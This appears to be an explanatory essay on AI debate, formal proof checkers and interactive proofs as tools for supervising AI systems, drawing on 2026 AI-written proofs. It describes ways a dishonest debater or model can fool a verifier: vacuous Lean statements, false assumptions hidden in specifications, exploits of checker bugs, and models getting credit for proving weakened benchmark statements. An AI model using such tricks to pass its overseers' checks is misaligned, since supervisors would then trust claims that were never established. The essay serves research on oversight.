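1. One debater writes out the transcript, a record of what the computation wrote at every step.
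2. The opponent names a step that they say is wrong, along with the earlier entries that this step used.
3. The judge reads those entries and checks the one step.

If the final answer is false, at least one step must be wrong given the entries it relies on. An honest opponent can find such a step by running the computation and locating the first step where the two transcripts differ. All earlier entries agree, so the error must be in that step. If the transcript is correct, any step the opponent challenges will pass the judge's check.

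Let *T* be the number of steps in the computation and *l* the length of a question to the oracle. An honest debater needs time on the order of *T* log *T*, and the judge needs time on the order of *l* log *T*. The judge queries the oracle a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol needs cross-examination, which lets the judge read a few entries of the transcript instead of the whole thing.

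The table compares the two debates with a judge who repeats the whole computation alone. *S* is the amount of memory the computation uses, and all entries omit constant factors.

| Design | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's oracle queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge checks everything | None after writing the argument | *T* log *T* | Up to *T* |
| Bisection | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Fixed number |
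| Written transcript | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Fixed number |

For a computation with a billion steps, a million bits of memory and questions of a thousand bits, the judge's work is roughly 30 billion operations when checking everything, 30 million in a debate with bisection and 30,000 in a debate with a written transcript. A modern computer performs 30 billion operations in seconds, so there is often little reason to reduce a machine verifier's work. A verifier that checks everything also doesn't need an honest opponent. Both debates do, because a false claim gets through if the opponent doesn't rerun the computation. Reducing the judge's work matters most when each oracle query means asking a person.

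The same theorem covers claims that need a proof. The debater first writes down the proof, and the dispute is then over the computation that checks it. The stated amounts of work are counted from that point, so they don't include finding the proof.

In their later work on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues called giving up recursion in this way a significant sacrifice. In the dispute over a code change, the coding debater would have to document completely how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

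### How much a proof checker can read in late 2026

AI systems now write complete formal proofs of difficult claims, which answers the practical objection that hardly anyone does. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant posed in 1979.

The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, both are sums of products, with one product for every way of picking a number from each row without using a column twice. They differ only in the signs of the products. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the determinant can be computed quickly, while the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table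 grows. The new theorem rules out any quick method for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications.

According to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026), Anthropic's proof consists of a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI's proof followed less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. When Anthropic released its proof, no mathematician had checked it, but Lean had checked every step. In a debate, the judge would have had to consider whether a strong enough opponent had searched the proof for flaws. Lean cannot check, however, whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean.

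The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and found the proof with Claude, posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. There was no paper, as *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out, so mathematicians had no ordinary written proof to read.

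A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof. They said they looked forward to work that would help explain its new ideas, so their confidence didn't depend on anyone understanding the argument. It rested partly on several separately written checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

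Sutherland (2026) published the checking times in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes and contains 1,468,418 declarations, mostly definitions and theorems. The checker con-leche accepted all of them in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, while another checker, nanoda, took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80. The main theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so its proof contained no gaps marked "sorry".

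Given these times, it now looks feasible for a judge to make the half a million random checks needed for an even chance of finding one false leaf. Con-leche checked about 450,000 declarations a minute, and many declarations involve far more than one simple inference.

Evidence that checked proofs contain fewer errors than unchecked ones is harder to find. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had Lean code. This supports the view only weakly, because if Lean made no difference, three papers picked at random would all lack Lean code about one time in six. The post also warns that nobody has systematically tested whether the Lean code in the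 other papers proves what it should.

Full checking has spread beyond mathematics. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Proofs like these used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Tests can miss such bugs, but a proof has to cover every input the theorem applies to.

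### True claims that nobody can prove

A proof checker keeps out false claims by rejecting everything unproved, including many truths. For example, the company that set the RSA-2048 challenge made its numbers from two primes of about equal length, so each prime factor of RSA-2048 should have more than 300 digits. Few cryptographers would expect a prime factor below 10²⁹⁹. But nobody has a proof that a checker would accept that there is none, because the evidence is about how the company produced the number.

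A proof that would fit on a few pages exists. It would name the two factors and show that both are prime, which rules out any smaller factor. But someone would have to factor RSA-2048 to write it. An honest debater who defended this claim before a proof checker would therefore lose, although the claim is almost certainly true.

Other truths may have no short proof. A proof that the first player can force a win in some large version of Go may be too long to write down, and then a checker can't help. Doubly-efficient debate has the same limit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether another protocol could keep the honest side's work feasible without requiring a transcript that a person could in principle read in full.

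Proof checkers make proofs easy to verify, but not to find. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which 凤凰网 recounts, the logician Kurt Gödel wrote that a machine able to find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps could entirely take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. Whether anything like it is possible is closely tied to whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The new theorem about the permanent doesn't settle whether P equals NP. If they differ, as most computer scientists believe, then some true claims have short proofs that no fast method will find.

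The Riemann hypothesis has been neither proved nor disproved in 167 years. Throughout that time, a debater who defended it before a proof checker would have lost, and so would one who denied it. A debate always produces a winner, but a proof checker can reject both sides, and that result gives no evidence about who was right.

A checker can fail to accept a finished proof for reasons unrelated to the argument. Sutherland found that older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the Riemann proof because they didn't support one kind of definition it uses. The checker lean4lean stopped at its default step limit on five of the 175,187 modules, and accepted them once the limit was raised. Engineers can fix problems like these, but until they do, an affected proof counts as missing even if it is sound.

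Defenders of full checking can reply that the losses are shrinking. A true claim that fails today may pass next year, when a stronger model finds the proof, while a false claim should never pass. Progress in 2026 supports this for mathematics and for some properties of software. It is much weaker evidence for claims that nobody knows how to state formally. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained a weaker model to check code by questioning a stronger one. They assumed that translating the programming task into a formal specification would be impractical or impossible.

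The losses matter more when someone has to act before a proof arrives. Mathematicians can leave the Riemann hypothesis open and get on with other work, but developers training a model can't always wait. If they reward only proofs that a checker accepts, the model gets no reward for either a lie or a truth it can't prove, so the reward doesn't favor the truth over the lie.

That falls short of what Barnes and Christiano wanted, which was a method for supervisors to learn any answer that a model can find efficiently. They were thinking of a model that recommends a plan because it predicts certain consequences, some of which people wouldn't like. A supervisor who relied on a proof checker would learn only about the consequences that the model could prove.

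Rejecting unproven claims is not always cautious either, because the verifier will reject an unproven warning that a plan is dangerous just as it rejects an unproven assurance that the plan is safe. Supervisors who require a proof of safety will turn down many safe plans, but if they instead require a proof of danger before rejecting a plan, they may approve one that the model had correctly identified as harmful.

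## The view that the error moves into what the checker takes as given

A supervisor who asks for a proof that a program is safe must first define "safe" in the proof checker's language. This definition is part of a specification, which consists of the formal statement to be proved and the definitions and assumptions behind it. The checker tests the proof only against the specification, so if the specification differs from what the supervisor meant by "safe", the checker will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

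In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected that once AI systems wrote the proofs, the difficulty would move to defining the specification correctly. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for the software verification company Runtime Verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that this has happened. They say the bottleneck is now specifications, models and the choice of assumptions.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

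Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 221 is prime, and so has to show that nothing from 2 to √221, which is about 14.9, divides it. A square root is the same as a power of one half, so the debater writes this statement in Lean:

```
theorem no_factor : ∀ d : ℕ, 2 ≤ d → d ≤ 221 ^ (1/2) → ¬ (d ∣ 221)
```

In words, if a natural number *d* is at least 2 and at most 221 to the power ½, then *d* doesn't divide 221. This statement has a valid proof of a line or two, though it looks false because 13 seems to be in that range and does divide 221. Lean treats 1/2 here as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0, and 221 to the power 0 is 1. The theorem therefore covers only numbers that are at least 2 and at most 1, and it holds because there are none.

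The proof contains no "sorry" and no added axiom. It would also work for RSA-2048, so a debater who could never have proved that RSA-2048 has no factors can submit something that looks like a proof of it. If the condition were *d* × *d* ≤ 221, the statement would express the intended claim, which is false and has no proof.

Xena gives an example of the opposite mistake. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write it in Lean uses the type ℕ, but ℕ includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. Anyone who tries to prove it will fail and eventually find out why. Failed proofs tend to expose mistakes that make a statement too strong, but a mistake that makes it too weak only makes the proof easier, and rewarding a model for accepted proofs does nothing to discourage it.

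*miniF2F*, a widely used set of competition problems in Lean, contained mistakes of the second sort. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found formal versions that left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption or covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. An AI system that proved one of these easier versions still got full credit.

### How often AI systems mistranslate

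Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had eight AI systems translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and two language models from different families, acting as judges, agreed that it matched the original. One system, an agent with access to tools, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but faithful translations for only 57.7%. Lean therefore accepted about 67 translations that the judges rejected. Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, but nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected.

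AI judges can wrongly reject a translation, so the researchers had stronger models review the rejected translations from the other seven systems. For six of those systems, the stronger models found real errors in 78–100% of the rejected translations.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, accepted GPT-6 Astra's translations for 83% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5's for the same share. It accepted its own for 21%, with a single attempt at each statement. Even so, errors accumulate when a theorem needs many new definitions. If each of ten definitions had an 83% chance of being right, and errors were independent, all ten would be right about 16% of the time.

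Researchers know less about definitions than about theorems. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier work on faithfulness concentrated on olympiad and undergraduate problems and didn't measure whether definitions were faithful. It introduces a test set of 200 graduate-level statements and definitions, all of which compile, to measure how well AI judges spot the unfaithful ones.

A large project at Meta shows what can happen when such judges do most of the checking. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) quotes a reader, Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of the books. In its paper, Meta claimed success on 56% of the book's target statements, but McCarthy found that none of them was accurate. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, mainly with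 other AI systems. McCarthy's finding covers only one book, so it doesn't give an error rate for the whole library.

Sometimes the formal theorem is correct but isn't the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code that Xena discusses, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who learns only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

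### Definitions and assumptions

A one-line theorem can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the company Axiom recently announced a computer-checked proof that the list is complete. According to the Xena post, a reader must trust about 5,600 lines of definitions, all in an AI-generated library, to know what the theorem means. Many of them describe the sporadic groups, which fit into none of the infinite families on the list. The post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines.

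The author considers the proof by Axiom's system the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. It is good evidence against some errors. If a faulty definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false. But if a definition accidentally let in extra groups, the list would still be complete, and the proof would succeed.

Authors can also add assumptions. In February 2026, shariq81's *Formally Verified a Millennium Prize Problem in Coq Yang-Mills Mass Gap* announced a solution to the mass gap problem in mathematical physics, which remains open. The proof passed Coq, a proof checker now called Rocq, but it relied on four axioms that shariq81 described as standard textbook results. Coq could confirm only that the conclusion followed from those axioms. Somebody still had to decide whether the axioms were true and whether their formal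 versions matched the textbooks.

If the assumptions contradict each other, a debater can prove any statement from them. This can happen by accident. The rule "*x* − 1 + 1 = *x*" looks harmless, but Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, so when *x* is 0 the rule becomes 1 = 0. Lean's list of axioms would include the rule if the author had declared it as an axiom. If the author instead made it a condition of the theorem, the list would not include it, and a reader would have to notice it in the theorem's statement.

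### Faults in the checker

Users also take the checker itself as given. In July 2026 it accepted a false proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof in Lean, produced with AI help and containing no "sorry". It exploited a bug in how Lean's kernel handled a complicated kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of False, a statement that should have no proof, and reported it. The developers published a fix within about an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

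The false proof also passed a second checker, Nanoda, which other programmers had written independently, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. Lean's release notes say that Nanoda had a different bug from Lean's kernel, and that Kumar's proof exploited both. The proof could also get past comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from untrusted sources. Earlier that month, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Lean considered comparator safe from that one because exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel.

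Slides from Lean (2026) recommend independent kernels because a disagreement between them can expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. This works well against accidental errors, since two teams seldom make the same mistake, but less well against a liar, who can look for a bug in each kernel and exploit both in the same proof.

Another defence is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that a project to verify Lean's checker in Lean found a bug. But errors can also arise outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside an absurdly short proof because of a bug in a function that splits strings.

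Once developers fix a checker, they can rerun old proofs and reject every one that relied on the bug, but repairing one specification doesn't help with the next. A bug that nobody has noticed yet is a harder problem. The people and AI systems that reviewed Kumar's proof recognized it as a cheat, but *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a wager that, within a year, a false proof of this kind will get past both kinds of reviewer.

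### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

The October 2026 project on 123 open-source libraries has an unusually clear specification. Anthropic and its partner Theorem started from fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes varied inputs to a library so that developers can watch for crashes. The team turned these tests into formal statements about compiled programs, and Claude wrote the proofs.

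EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer requires to be true at a certain point. The programs are compiled for RISC-V processors, use a single thread and include all the library code they need. The proofs assume a fixed amount of memory and a formal model of how Linux behaves.

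According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Rocq checked about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 for a program with 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also prepared fixes for the hundreds of bugs the work uncovered.

These theorems cover only the code that the test programs reach, so they don't establish that a whole library is free of bugs. A picture decoder that returned a blank image for every file would satisfy the specification unless an assertion in the test ruled this out. Most phones and servers use other processors, so they run different machine code from the code in the proofs. The model also excludes problems with threads, dynamically loaded libraries and misbehaving hardware, as OpenNET notes.

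Still, "does not crash" is easy to understand, and it means the same thing for every library. The proofs also share a model of the processor and of Linux, which is much of what a reviewer has to trust. Reviewing that model carefully once benefits all 239 theorems, though a mistake in it could undermine all of them. In a separate project on software called SP1, the Ethereum Foundation lists similar things to trust: the processor model, the tools that translate code into Lean, and the theorem statements with their axioms and hypotheses.

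A verified program can still have bugs in code that its theorem doesn't cover. According to *Who watches the watchers*, Lean had checked that a compression program could compress any data under 1 gigabyte and then decompress it to recover the original. A Claude agent attacked the program with more than 105 million fuzzing runs and found two bugs, neither of them in the proved code. One, in a part of the program that no specification covered, could make it stop responding. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need. The theorem also doesn't guarantee any compression, since two functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy it.

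### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

In October 2026, OpenAI presented a computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists had relied on the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Five outside experts agreed to assess the result.

In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal account. They had their answer by 25 November. They wrote that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

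The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. It is easy to write a test with this kind of weakness. For example, a theory of particles that never interact meets the usual general requirements for a quantum field theory, so it would pass a test containing only those requirements even though it isn't Yang–Mills theory.

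The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them. The claim was therefore true, although the original specification hadn't established it. The committee also had to judge whether OpenAI had properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on, and concluded that it hadn't.

### Can a specification hide a flaw that neither side can find?

A dishonest debater can put an obfuscated argument into a specification. A proof checker rejects the liar's tree of four leaves because the false leaf has no proof. But the liar can turn the leaves into assumptions and prove "if all four leaves are true, then F", where F is the false conclusion. The checker accepts this because every inference is valid. A tree with twenty levels would add about a million assumptions to the specification, and, as in the original problem, neither debater would know which one is false.

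In pure mathematics, a judge can prevent this by rejecting every assumption beyond the standard axioms. This is harder for software, since a proof about a running program needs some model of the machine. The judge can at least reject any model written by the debaters. If a supervisor settles the specification before the debate starts, a liar cannot fill it with convenient assumptions.

A flaw in the definitions is harder to hide, because a proof of a false claim has to use the flaw somewhere. In the Lean theorem about 221, the proof never uses the assumption that *d* is a factor, which would be strange in a real proof about factors. The honest debater can also try the known factor 13. It is at least 2, as required, but Lean evaluates "13 ≤ 221 ^ (1/2)" as false, which shows where the error is.

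Nobody knows a factor of RSA-2048 to test with, but the same flaw would still show up on smaller numbers. Another flaw could affect only cases that nobody can construct. Suppose a long specification for an access system contains a clause that admits anyone whose password is a prime factor of RSA-2048. Both debaters can prove that such a password exists, but neither can produce one, and random tests will practically never hit it. Somebody would have to find the clause by reading the specification.

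Defenders of full checking can answer that reading the specification is usually feasible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports a proof with 13 million lines of Lean, while the theorem fits on one line. Anthropic also reports that Comparator confirmed that this line matched the version in Mathlib. At a hundred lines an hour, someone could read the 5,600 lines of definitions for the classification of finite simple groups in 56 hours, while reading the Fermat proof would take 65 working years. Barnes and Christiano exempted arguments small enough to search from their pessimism, and most specifications seem to be that small.

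But a specification can be short compared with its proof and still be hard to write. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the team found it harder to write the "trusted base" than to produce the proofs. They made review easier by putting the English theorems from their paper next to the Lean versions.

Reviewers can also test a specification with examples. In their October project, Anthropic and Theorem had Claude build an interpreter for part of Python and prove that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof didn't show that the description matched real Python, so the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed 99.95% of the time and that the differences were edge cases the team already knew about.

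When examples are scarce, reviewers can judge a formal statement by what follows from it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) proposes doing this with a language model and a prover, and it introduces a benchmark of statements whose meaning has drifted in known ways.

Random examples work best for catching common errors. If a fault affects one generated program in a billion, 1.7 million random tests will miss it about 99.8% of the time, and a liar can deliberately choose a fault that rare. Some definitions have no simple examples to try. Before October 2026, nobody had a proven example of a four-dimensional quantum Yang–Mills theory to compare with OpenAI's definition, so the committee had to work out which properties such a theory must have.

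The evidence from practice is encouraging but one-sided. Reviewers found the weak Yang–Mills test, the inaccurate textbook translations and the false Collatz proof, but these accounts can't include a flaw that everyone missed. If two debaters disagree about whether a definition captures what a supervisor meant, they can narrow the dispute to a single line, but a person, or a model trained to predict that person's judgment, still has to decide what the line should mean.

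## The view that the problem returns when a step needs an outside answer

A proof checker reads every step of a proof, while the judge in a debate reads only the step an opponent picks. A judge made of code has the advantage over a human judge of being exact, and a second advantage is that it can check a long computation without an opponent while reading very little of it. Opponents of this view argue that the second advantage disappears once a step depends on a person, a database or an experiment, and that errors nobody can find may then return.

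### Checking a sum without adding it up

The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan invented around 1990. As *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes it, the protocol turns a claim about the sum of 2ᴺ values of a polynomial into a claim about one value at a random point.

A prover claims to know the sum of the polynomial *f*(*x*, *y*) = *xy* + 2*x* over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are *f*(0, 0) = 0, *f*(0, 1) = 0, *f*(1, 0) = 2 and *f*(1, 1) = 3, so the sum is 5. A verifier could easily add these up, but a polynomial with 40 variables would have about a trillion values to add.

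An honest prover sums *f* over *y* only and sends the resulting polynomial in *x*, which here is *f*(*x*, 0) + *f*(*x*, 1) = 2*x* + 3*x* = 5*x*. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum of 5, which they do, since 0 + 5 = 5.

Now suppose the prover claims 6. Sending 5*x* would expose the lie, so the prover must send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 6*x*. But two different straight lines meet in at most one point, and 5*x* and 6*x* meet only at 0. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37. The prover's polynomial gives 20 at 37 (222 minus twice 101), while the true one gives 84. The prover must now defend a new false claim, that *f*(37, 0) + *f*(37, 1) is 20.

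The second round removes *y* in the same way. The true polynomial is *f*(37, *y*) = 37*y* + 74. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 84, but the prover needs a sum of 20, so it sends another false polynomial, such as 20*y*.

| Round | True polynomial | Liar's polynomial | Random point | True value | Liar's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5*x* | 6*x* | *x* = 37 | 84 | 20 |
| 2 | 37*y* + 74 | 20*y* | *y* = 10 | 40 | 99 |

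No variables remain, so the verifier computes *f*(37, 10) itself. It gets 40, the liar's polynomial gives 99, and the verifier rejects. The liar would have escaped if the verifier had picked 0 in the first round or 61 in the second, where the two lines meet. The chance of that is about 2%.

MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give the general bound. If the polynomial has *m* variables, none with an exponent above *d*, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p*, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most *md*/*p*. With 40 variables, exponents of at most 1 and a 128-bit prime, that probability is less than one in 10³⁶. The verifier reads 40 short polynomials and evaluates *f* once.

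Nobody has to find the error here, because a lie about one value among a trillion changes the total, and to defend the wrong total the liar must send a polynomial that differs from the true one at almost every point. A careful liar can still pass every check except the last, as in the example above, so the protocol works only if the verifier can evaluate *f* at a point like (37, 10), which isn't one of the inputs in the sum.

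### From sums to PSPACE

Irving and colleagues described a debate as a formula that alternates between "there is" and "for every" and ends in a fast judge program *H*. Because *H* is a program, someone can write it as a circuit of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and then turn the logic into arithmetic:

- "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab*.
- "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).
- "not *a*" becomes 1 − *a*.

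When *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, the arithmetic gives the same answers as the logic. It also gives an answer when *a* is 37, which has no meaning in logic, and sum-check uses such values. "For every *y*" means that the statement holds for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, so it becomes the product of the two values. "There is an *x*" becomes the "or" of the two values.

The whole debate is now one long calculation. A prover and a verifier can remove its variables one at a time, much as in sum-check, with extra steps that stop the exponents from growing too large. At the end, the verifier evaluates the polynomial version of *H* at one random point.

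Adi Shamir used this method to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP (interactive proof) is the class of questions that a fast verifier can settle by making random choices and questioning one untrusted prover. A single prover could therefore convince the verifier that the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A judge made of code can reach PSPACE with one prover, which it does not need to trust, whereas debate needs two AI systems and relies on the honest one being able to refute the other.

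### Proofs that a verifier reads in a few places

A similar method works for written proofs. In the liar's tree with a million leaves, a judge who checks a thousand at random will almost certainly miss the one false leaf. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the early 1990s, removes this difficulty for formal proofs. Anyone with a formal proof can rewrite it in a longer, redundant format. A verifier then reads a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is, and catches a false proof with 99% probability.

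The redundancy spreads any error across the proof, as the polynomials did for the sum. Whatever a liar writes, an attempt to prove a false statement in this format breaks the verifier's rules at a large share of the places the verifier might check. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes a mathematician who becomes highly confident of a theorem after reading only a few symbols of its proof.

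The computer scientists who developed these ideas saw uses for them beyond mathematics. Walfish and Blumberg, in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, quote a 1991 paper predicting that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run unreliable software on untested hardware.

The prover must not be able to change the proof after learning which parts the verifier will check. In practice, the prover first sends a hash of the whole proof, which fixes its contents. Cryptographers call the result an argument, using the word in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Thaler explains that a convincing argument for a false statement may exist, but finding one would take an enormous amount of computing power.

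### The prover still does the work

These methods reduce how much the verifier has to read, but the prover does as much work as before, and often more. In sum-check with 40 variables, the prover must still add up about a trillion values. Shamir's protocol requires far more work from the prover. According to MIT, the prover needs at least 2^(*S* log *S*) steps for a computation that uses *S* bits of memory, which is about 10²⁰⁰ steps for 100 bits. A later protocol, GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, reduces the prover's work to a fixed power of the computation's size, but the verifier saves time only if the computation doesn't have too many steps that must be done one after another.

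Thaler writes that early general-purpose designs would have taken a prover trillions of years even for very short computations. Newer designs are practical enough for some uses, notably on blockchains, but proving still takes a lot of computation.

Sum-check therefore wouldn't have helped anyone prove the true half of the liar's claim about RSA-2048. To show that there is no factor below X, a prover could count the factors in that range and let a verifier check that the count is zero. The verifier would need only about a thousand rounds, but the prover, using the straightforward method, might have to add up some 10³⁰⁸ values. A proof also has to be found before anyone can rewrite it in the PCP format.

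Computers can already read quickly, though. Reducing the amount to read would help most when a person has to spend time on every item, but these methods fail in that case.

### A study with no number

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher asks an AI system to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and statistically combine the remaining randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. The statistics are ordinary computation, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgment, which the theory represents as an oracle.

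Suppose there are four studies, numbered (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the oracle returns 1 if an expert would call a study sound and 0 if not. A prover claims that three are sound. Sum-check works until its last step, when the verifier needs the oracle's value at (37, 10). No study has that number, so the expert has nothing to judge.

The verifier could try to define the missing value. Exactly one polynomial without squares or higher powers matches the expert's four answers, and its value at (37, 10), modulo 101, is

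21 × answer(0, 0) + 44 × answer(0, 1) + 71 × answer(1, 0) + 67 × answer(1, 1).

None of the four weights is zero, so changing any one answer changes the value, and the verifier needs all four answers to compute it. With a million studies it would need a million answers, and the protocol was supposed to avoid asking for them all. The verifier can't simply ask the prover for the value either, because the prover may lie.

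One exception is an oracle that is already a polynomial. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, built a protocol for this case in which the verifier queries the oracle only once. They suggest that the oracle could be a database, since anyone can extend a table of 0s and 1s to a polynomial. But someone the verifier trusts must answer queries to the extended table correctly, and the table must exist beforehand. This may work for an archive of web pages, but not for an expert's opinions about studies they haven't read yet.

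### The relativisation heuristic

A result relativises if it stays true no matter which oracle all the parties can query. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Researchers showed in the 1990s that if everyone can query a random oracle, which gives each question a fixed answer chosen by chance, a single prover can no longer settle every problem in PSPACE. The PCP theorem also fails with some oracles.

Debate does relativise. The judge program *H* can query the oracle, but the debaters' moves are still strings of 0s and 1s, so its queries only concern studies that exist. Debate doesn't require turning *H* into a polynomial. The second debater thus restores what the single prover loses, which is the main theoretical reason to use debate when a person's judgment is involved.

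The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute turned this into a heuristic that an interactive proof result has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that people resemble oracles, because we can ask a person questions but can't write the person down as a circuit or evaluate that circuit at a non-Boolean input such as 37.

The team presents this as a heuristic partly because it hasn't defined exactly what a non-relativising result is, and partly because someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule. The team would welcome such an application, since methods that don't relativise are often more powerful.

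The rule also has a stated exception. It covers messy settings where something like a person does the verifying, but other techniques may work when a stronger verifier is available. The team's example is self-proving models. Chen and colleagues explain that these models give an answer and then prove it correct to a verifier, but only for computations that already have interactive proofs. A proof checker is also a stronger verifier in this sense, so the rule is no objection to full checking in pure mathematics, where every step is a formal inference, but it does apply once a step needs an outside answer.

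### Why a cleverer protocol doesn't help

In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that no single-prover method can work for all computations in the random oracle model (ROM). The failure of one method would not have shown that every method fails. They published the result in the proceedings of a cryptography conference in December 2025.

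They show that for any number of steps *t*, there is a computation of that length for which the verifier has to ask the oracle roughly as many questions as it would if it ran the computation alone. This remains true if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds, if the protocol only has to withstand dishonest provers with limited computing power, and if the verifier is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

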